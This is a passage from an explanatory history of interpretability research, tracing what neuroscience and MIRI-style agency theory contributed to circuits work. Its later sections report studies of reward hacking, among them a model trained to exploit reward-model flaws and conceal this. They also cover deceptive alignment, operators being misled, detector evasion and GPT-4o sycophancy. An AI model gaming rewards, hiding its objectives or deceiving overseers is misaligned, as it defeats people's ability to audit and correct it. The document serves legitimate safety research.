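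A researcher studying an artificial network also has its weights, which show whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the full set of connections between the neurons in a brain, but such a map lacks this information. The researcher also knows the exact formula each artificial neuron uses, and so can try to read the algorithm from the weights and formulas.

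Convolutional networks are also easier to study because they reuse weights. If a network applies one edge detector at 100 by 100 positions, it has 10,000 neurons but only one set of weights to understand. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early visual layers of InceptionV1, as Olah generously defines them, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small team to study them all.

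The next advantage Olah lists is feature visualization, which was supposed to show what causes a neuron to fire. Neuroscientists can make images using an artificial network that imitates living cells, but Olah doubted that this could establish causes equally well, because part of an image might excite the artificial neurons without mattering to the real cell. The later mouse experiments partly answered this doubt, since the researchers also tested the living cells with parts of the images blanked out.

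Artificial networks are also easier to intervene on. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which controls cells with light, to silence neurons or force them to fire. In an artificial network, anyone can set a neuron to any value or edit a single weight. By 2021, David Bau and colleagues had removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and Jacob Hilton and colleagues had made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

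Lastly, everyone can study the same network. Two neuroscientists can study the same species but not the same neuron, and even the one who found a neuron soon loses access to it, because probes have to come out and animals die. Circuits researchers all know that neuron 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. Olah could sometimes recognise which neurons a colleague had used to make a picture posted online. The work also avoids harming animals, though Olah thought people should consider whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern.

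Not all of these advantages carried over to language models. Transformers reuse the same weights at every token position, but feature visualization does not transfer to text. Researchers inside an AI lab or working on an open model kept the most important advantage, access to the weights, though people outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's weights.

### Counting the references in *Zoom In*

Reference lists are a cruder but less subjective check on what a team was reading. *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues has 44 entries. The count below classes an entry as neuroscience if it studies a living nervous system or compares a network with one, as biology if it studies any other living things, and as theories of agency if it gives a general account of goals, planning or choice.

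| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Machine learning, including its visual tools and an interview with a researcher | 35 |
| Neuroscience | 6 |
| Other biology | 2 |
| History and philosophy of science | 1 |
| Theories of agency | 0 |

Of the six neuroscience entries, only Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper underlies a method. The other five support one of the essay's conclusions, universality. Three of them compare artificial networks with the visual system, and two report on cells in monkeys that respond to curves and the shapes of boundaries. The biology entries are Hooke's *Micrographia* and Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology.

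The numbers depend on which references count as neuroscience. Leaving out comparisons between networks and brains would reduce neuroscience to three entries. Including machine learning papers that draw on neuroscience, directly or indirectly, would raise the count, because the study of single neurons by Morcos and colleagues adapted its selectivity index from neuroscience, and every convolutional network is based partly on Hubel and Wiesel's work. A count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a reference the whole argument depends on.

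The bigger problem is that a reference list doesn't record advice. Brian Wandell's criticism changed how the team tested its neurons, but none of his papers is among the 44 entries in *Zoom In*'s reference list. Olshausen isn't listed either and appears only in the acknowledgements, where the team thanks 13 people in connection with neuroscience. A historical note adds that the team had presented its ideas at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The references alone make *Zoom In* look like a machine learning essay that occasionally mentions neuroscience, but the acknowledgements show much closer contact with the field. That contact is also relevant to how we read Olah's disclaimer a year later.

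The influence of neuroscience also varied across the field, so one essay can't represent all of it. The 2021 transformer work relied mainly on linear algebra, while the whole plan of the 2026 workspace study came from a theory of the brain.

### Sorting the debts

| Kind of debt | Main examples | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Neurons that "fire"; circuit motifs | Little, since other words would have done |
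| Methods | Tuning curves, drawn stimuli, collecting the images that excite a neuron most | A lot for image classifiers, much less for transformers |
| Ideas | Sparse coding, global workspace theory | A lot, though sparse coding also arrived through machine learning |
| People and advice | Wandell on tuning curves; Dehaene and Naccache on the workspace | A lot for particular experiments |

Biology outside neuroscience belongs almost entirely in the first row, because its comparisons gave the circuits researchers no way to measure anything.

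Circuits-style interpretability borrowed only some of its methods from neuroscience, even where it borrowed the most. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their curve detectors, and only three of them use classic techniques of visual neuroscience.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the best example of an idea from neuroscience shaping the research itself, because the researchers used the idea to choose their experiments. The paper starts from five properties of conscious access in people. The researchers searched only for representations with one of these properties, that the model could put them into words, and then tested whether the same representations had the other four.

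It also led to a new way of training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The team trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations even when uninterrupted, which it had not been directly trained to do. Removing the newly implanted concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This supports the idea behind the training, but the prediction requires only that speech and silent reasoning share representations, not that the rest of global workspace theory is true.

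Dehaene and Naccache also advised on the study, exchanging several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026. The study was still changing then, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary uses a different typeface for passages about findings that arrived after their first draft.

The "almost every concept" claim is therefore defensible if it means that neuroscientists or connectionists had the concepts earlier. It is much less convincing as an account of methods, because the most distinctive methods depend on gradients and weights, which neuroscientists lack. The largest influences were a few particular ideas and people, which is easy to miss in a claim about whole fields.

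### Whether the inheritance helped

Sharkey calls the inheritance unfortunate because computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, and blames this slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains. One commenter suggested that artificial networks remove most of the practical obstacles, so if researchers still struggle to understand them with the same approach, the approach itself may be wrong. Sharkey agreed that the framework might need replacing but expected the right one to be closer to current ideas than the commenter did.

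Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had tested the approach in 2017. They applied neuroscience's methods to a simulated microprocessor, which engineers designed and fully understand, but the methods did not reveal how the chip works. For example, removing one transistor might stop a chip from running one video game but not another. A researcher who applied the usual reasoning about brain damage would conclude that the transistor is specific to the first game. But a transistor only switches a current on or off, and this one may help perform a general operation, such as addition, that the second game doesn't need.

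One objection is that a microprocessor is too unlike a brain for the test to be fair. Lindsay (2022) proposed trained networks as a better test in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Artificial neurons add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, as brain cells roughly do, so data from them are more likely to meet the assumptions built into neuroscience's tools. The network does not have to work the way a brain does, because a useful tool should reveal something about either, just as it should work on two different species.

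Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses. Lindsay considers this an advantage for testing an analysis method, since researchers who already know the answer can fool themselves into thinking that the method led them to it. The proposed check is to turn the result of an analysis into a hypothesis, then run an experiment on the network that could prove it wrong. If the prediction fails, the analysis has not identified the algorithm. Researchers can observe the whole network, so they cannot blame a failure on a region they did not record, as they could when studying a brain.

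Some popular tools had already done badly. Lindsay cites the work of Morcos and colleagues on selective neurons, and a 2019 study of a common technique that compares two systems by checking which inputs produce similar responses in each. In recurrent networks, the measured similarity between networks depended partly on details unrelated to what the networks do.

The circuits work on curve detectors does fairly well on such a test, because the handwritten copy of the detectors worked. But making the copy depended on reading the weights, so its success does not show that neuroscience's tools would have been enough without access to the weights.

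*Trading places* is more pessimistic. It argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been adopting each other's aims, with neuroscientists now building models that predict brain activity and machine learning researchers looking for causes. According to The Transmitter, the machine learning researchers will run into problems that neuroscientists already have, including the number of experiments needed. In the worst case, fully understanding a circuit means silencing different subsets of its neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with every neuron added. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Settling for an approximate understanding does not solve the problem.

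Another problem is the localisation illusion, in which an experiment ties a function to the wrong part of a network. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of neurons A and B is positive. Neuron A carries the answer, as 1 or −1, while neuron B is always 0 in normal use. If a researcher sets B to 3 when A is −1, the sum becomes 2 and the answer flips from "no" to "yes". The researcher might conclude that B stores the answer, though it normally plays no part. The essay adds that people can also change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the region such experiments identify. A simplified description of a network's activity can also fit the training data well but fail on a different kind of data.

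These are good reasons to distrust any single intervention, but they don't show that the circuits approach must fail. A worst-case result covers networks with no helpful structure, but some real circuits, such as the one for curves, have a lot of it. In the invented example, a researcher could catch the mistake by checking whether B is ever active on ordinary inputs, which is easy in an artificial network and often impossible in a brain.

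Still, nobody has shown that most of a large language model is as orderly as the curve circuit, and attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Lindsay makes a modest case for continuing, arguing that a network should at least have some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. If extensive study showed that simple explanations are mostly out of reach, neuroscientists would need to know that too. *Trading places* also ends by welcoming the exchange between the two fields, mainly because it has exposed weaknesses in the tools they share.

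### Olah's appeal to neuroscientists

In 2026, Olah asked neuroscientists for help in a video keynote at Cosyne, the largest conference in computational neuroscience. Olah asked the organisers not to post the recording, but an attendee described the talk from notes and memory in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

According to this account, Olah said that this would not be a regular keynote because only two to three years were left to influence how AI affects the world. Olah's worries included AI weapons, authoritarian governments strengthened by AI, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The technical part described Anthropic's research on representations of emotions in language models. Throughout the talk, Olah told the audience that they could help explain these systems. Brains and language models both have neurons, and language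 models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. In 2021, Olah had used the ease of studying artificial networks to urge interpretability researchers to set their own direction, but in this talk it was a reason for neuroscientists to join them.

The attendee found both arguments correct but thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Ten years earlier, people went into neuroscience either to study intelligence in general or to understand brains, and had little need to choose between the two. Since then, many of those interested in intelligence have left for AI, which has far more money. Those who stayed tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. The attendee was probably still more interested in worm intelligence than in superhuman intelligence.

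The talk was poorly received. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people joked about the talk in the conference chat, which another attendee thought was in poor taste.

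## What theories of agency and goals contributed, 2014 to 2026

While Olah's teams were studying neurons, another group of researchers was trying to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal. Many worked at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They also worried that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, but most started from logic and mathematics instead of trained networks.

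### Diamonds, dollar bills and bottle caps

MIRI published a research agenda in 2014 with six supporting papers. It retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one about machine learning, according to a later note in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the researchers would divide their time about equally between the two agendas.

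Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that some theory has to come first when mistakes can cost lives. They compared the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

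One of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems, ontology identification, is closely related to interpretability. Suppose a machine's goal is to make diamonds, and its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The machine's model of the world might be a computer program that has no explicit reference to atoms. Someone then has to work out which parts of the model correspond to carbon in order to tell how much diamond the model predicts a plan will produce. Circuits researchers do something similar when they look for a network's representation of a wheel. But Soares and Fallenstein stated the problem for idealised programs and did not offer a procedure for neural networks.

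In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) asked how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Standard theories treat an agent like a video game player, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. But a robot is part of the world it acts on, so its choice is also a fact about that world. This can make it hard for the robot to reason about what would happen if it chose differently, even when it is only choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

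Suppose a program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5.
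3. The second half is true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the program does not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program can prove this.
5. A result called Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", it can prove P.

Given enough time, the program therefore proves P and takes the smaller bill.

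*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) dealt more directly with trained networks. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network could carry out its own search, with an objective different from the one used to train it. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door, it would then skilfully find its way to the red object.

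An observer can describe any system's behaviour, even a bottle cap's, as the pursuit of some objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and this gave interpretability researchers something to look for.

### Why the circuits papers did without these ideas

The first circuits researchers studied an image classifier, which probably had no goal. Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as an example of networks that training optimises but that do not generally optimise anything themselves.

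In the main circuits papers, researchers define features as directions, read circuits from the weights and test them with handwritten copies or random text. None of these steps requires them to identify an objective, a search or a choice in the network. The toy models of superposition are trained to minimise a loss, but that loss is part of the training procedure, not a goal of the finished network.

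Olsson and colleagues mentioned learned optimisers only as a possibility and found no evidence of them. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them.

The puzzles about embedded agents contributed even less, because a researcher who sets a weight to zero and reruns the network is outside the system, like someone playing a video game. Asking what the network would do with a different weight raises no paradox, since the researcher can change the weight and see.

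### What Olah wanted interpretability for

Olah had been thinking about AI safety for years before *Zoom In*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. It illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or disable its own vision so it could not see any mess. The paper described MIRI's work as more philosophical and not focused much on modern machine learning. It included understanding what complicated systems are doing in a list of related topics near the end, alongside privacy and fairness, rather than among the five problems.

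*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gave a fuller account of Olah's motives. Olah thought the most important use of interpretability was to catch problems before a system was deployed. If researchers found that a model had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

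Olah also hoped that researchers could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and could give a model feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers. The last idea was "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict something, study what it had learned, and then make their own decisions, so the model would never need to act in the world. Olah thought agents would probably outcompete such systems.

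In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger warned that auditing might fail against a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well during training to protect a different goal. The idea of deceptive alignment came from the work on learned optimisers. The wording is Hubinger's, so the post is weak evidence that Olah thought in these terms. In a comment, Olah called the account pretty accurate and credited any new ideas in it to the community around *Distill*. Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI", and the idea owed much to Shan Carter and the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen. In 2021, Olah still had no confident view of what the safety problem was and said that theorising about it in advance could easily lead people astray.

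Safety concerns, including fear about the goals networks might learn, therefore gave Olah a reason to look inside networks, but they did not supply the methods.

### An agent that recognised the coin

Agents trained to play games are a better place to look for goals. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to the right, avoids saws and enemies, and collects a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. One output of the agent's network gives a probability for each possible move. The other, the value function, estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin, with a small discount for delay.

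The team traced the value function back to features in a middle layer. Coins raised the function's estimate and obstacles lowered it. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background briefly raised the estimate from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified the shape as a coin.

To test these findings, the researchers edited the weights to make the agent blind to saws. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect saws.

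No theory of learned goals guided this work. Its methods, including the factorisation later used on high-low frequency detectors, came from research on image classifiers. In a broad sense, a theory of choice did help, because reinforcement learning, which trains systems to choose actions that earn reward, supplied the value function, an output with a known meaning that the team could trace backwards. But the agent's designers had built in the value function, and it predicts success without choosing the moves.

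In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents similar to the one in *Understanding RL Vision* on levels with the coin at the far right, then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The published agent from *Understanding RL Vision* did the same when the group tested it on such levels. Finding a feature that detected coins and raised the value function had therefore not shown that the agent was trying to reach coins.

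The group also found that the value estimate rose much more at the sight of the far wall than of the coin. A commenter pointed out that the group's version of the game differed slightly from the one the published agent had learned, which makes the comparison of features less certain. The agent's indifference to the coin is clear from its behaviour alone, though. Putting coins in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

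### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also used a theory of agency to define what had gone wrong. They took a distinction from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others between agents, whose behaviour aims at a goal, and devices, which simply follow a rule. The test compares how well each description predicts a path τ through the environment:

p(τ, agent) = Σ over goals R of p(τ given R) × prior(R)

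p(τ, device) = Σ over rules d of p(τ given d) × prior(d).

If the first number is larger on average and the system earns little reward, the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose a maze has three junctions, each with two exits. If all fixed rules are equally likely, any particular path has a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Now suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, a corner or a piece of cheese, and takes the exit towards its goal 90% of the time. The routes to the two goals divide only at the last junction, so the path to the corner has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if the goal is the corner and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if it is the cheese. The average, 0.405, is higher than 0.125, so this path is evidence for the agent description. Under that description, the probability that the goal is the corner is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.081) = 0.9.

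This gives "goal" a precise meaning, but it uses only behaviour, depends on which goals the researcher thought to include, and does not show where in the network to look.

### A mouse drawn to the corner

One of the group's tasks did lead to a study of a network's internals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the task to an idea Hubinger had in 2019. During training, a mouse has to find cheese that is always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere after training, the mouse often still went to the corner.

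In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. They first asked when it went for the cheese and when for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, a simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it.

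About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The team looked through them and found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To check, the team replaced the activations of those 11 channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

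The team then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. They measured such effects with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along a path. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when the team changed one channel and 0.695 when it changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

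This study drew on a theory of goals more than any other described here. Its supervisor, Alexander Turner, was developing shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate urges, each active in certain situations, instead of one fixed objective. The team invited others to make predictions before it published the results. It concluded that the network had "multiple, context-dependent goals". The theory guided what the team looked for in the mouse's choices, but the team found the channels by eye and tested them with standard interpretability methods.

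The result fits shard theory but doesn't confirm it, because a single rule that weighs the distance to the cheese against the pull of the corner could produce similar choices. A harder problem, raised by one reader, is that the 11 channels might represent where the mouse believes the cheese is rather than its desire for cheese. Changing them would then deceive the mouse without changing its goal. Moving the cheese has the same kind of effect, so researchers can't use this experiment to tell the two explanations apart. They first have to decide what would count as a goal inside this network.

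### Plans for pushing boxes

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning matters because a box pushed into a corner can get stuck for good. The network had no built-in planner, but earlier researchers had noticed that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

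Bush's team trained linear classifiers on the network's activations. For each square, one classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. These predictions formed a map of the network's intended route. The map improved as the network computed, and seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers added the classifiers' vectors for a different route to the activations, the network often followed that route.

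In this study, the researchers used an account of planning to help choose what to measure. They looked for representations of future actions and for signs that the network was evaluating and revising them. They drew the account from reinforcement learning and ordinary search algorithms, not from MIRI's work on embedded agents. The result is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a learned optimiser, though it shows more about how the network forms a plan than about how it represents the objective.

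In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a strong chess network and found that it represents moves it is likely to make later. Jenner had been unsure whether more theory would help interpretability, so he tried existing methods on a concrete problem instead.

### Finding a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic brought the auditing game to language models in 2025. They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs have flaws. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit many of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited some preferences left out of this further training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list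 of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Amodei later described the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to find flaws.

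The question came from the worry about hidden goals. Olah's team had used the same kind of game by 2019. The teams had no formal theory of goals to guide their search. It is hard to judge how much interpretability contributed to the success, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the odd preferences. The organisers also knew the right answer, so they could recognise it when a team found it.

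### The case that reading the parts is not enough

Critics argue that these methods will fail on a system whose goals nobody planted. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has tried to specify what theory would have to add. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different minds will tend to form the same concepts. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions made from a distance. The hypothesis resembles the universality claim, but Wentworth also tries to explain which features should recur and why.

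In 2022 Wentworth built on this idea in a proposal called "retarget the search". If an advanced system contains a general search procedure that takes a goal as input, researchers could find where the goal is stored and replace it with the system's own concept of what people want. They would need to identify the search procedure, its target and the right concept, and a long list of features would not be enough to do that.

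Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in the same year that developers could find a dangerous plan inside a system and still not know how to build a system without one. If they train a system until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, they may also be training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. In 2023, Soares added that deception need not be a separate part of a system. A capable system might combine harmless-looking steps, such as restating a problem and noticing which answers people accept, into a plan that misleads its operators, and someone who inspected each step separately might find nothing wrong.

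Another critic argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, that conceptual advances were more urgent and that interpretability was unlikely to help with them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) supports the field but thinks it has not "really come close" to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, its developers noticed from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed the problem without finding the circuit responsible. Potts also wants deeper theory, but mainly causal theories of how AI systems work.

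Some of these objections have good answers. Yudkowsky's point about detectors applies when developers train against them. Using interpretability only to check a finished model, as in the auditing game, creates much less pressure toward reasoning that detectors miss, though repeatedly discarding models that fail would restore some of that pressure. Researchers can also answer Soares in part by studying how steps combine. They can change a representation and observe how the whole system behaves, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested.

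The maze network is a problem for Wentworth's proposal. Mini and colleagues found that it had several overlapping ways of tracking the cheese, but they found no search procedure and no single place that held the goal. If larger systems are similar, a theory that assumes a search with a replaceable target could lead researchers to look for something that does not exist. But the network is very small, and Wentworth's proposal concerns much more capable systems. The Sokoban result makes it more plausible that such systems will contain a search.

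Soares's and Wentworth's central point still holds despite these replies. In both CoinRun and the maze, researchers found representations of the rewarded object before anyone could say whether the agent wanted it. In CoinRun, moving the coin provided the answer. Researchers designed that behavioural test because they were worried about learned goals.

### How far the history can settle the question

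Circuits researchers explained curve detectors, induction heads and superposition without a theory of agency. Their success does not show that researchers can judge a system's goals without one, because most of the systems in these studies either had no goals, as with photograph classifiers, or had goals that someone already knew. In CoinRun, the maze and Sokoban, the designers had chosen the reward and could list the likely substitute goals, such as reaching the wall or the corner. The organisers had planted the language model's objective themselves.

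If a system had learned an unexpected goal, researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against. They would have to decide whether a representation was a goal, a belief or a prediction, and whether a tendency seen in one setting would continue in another. To do this, they would need a working definition of a goal, even if it was only a list of experiments that would distinguish a goal from a belief.

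The need for such a definition does not show that the existing theories provide it. The puzzle of the two dollar bills concerns a program that reasons perfectly about its own source code, and no one has used the puzzle to find anything in a trained network. The distinction between a network's objective and its apparent objective has been more useful, because it led to the maze that Mini and colleagues studied. The history can't show what would have happened if more people had tried to connect the two fields. In a later review of Hubinger's post, the researcher Daniel Filan doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would work for powerful systems, and pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as Filan knew, nothing from looking inside them.
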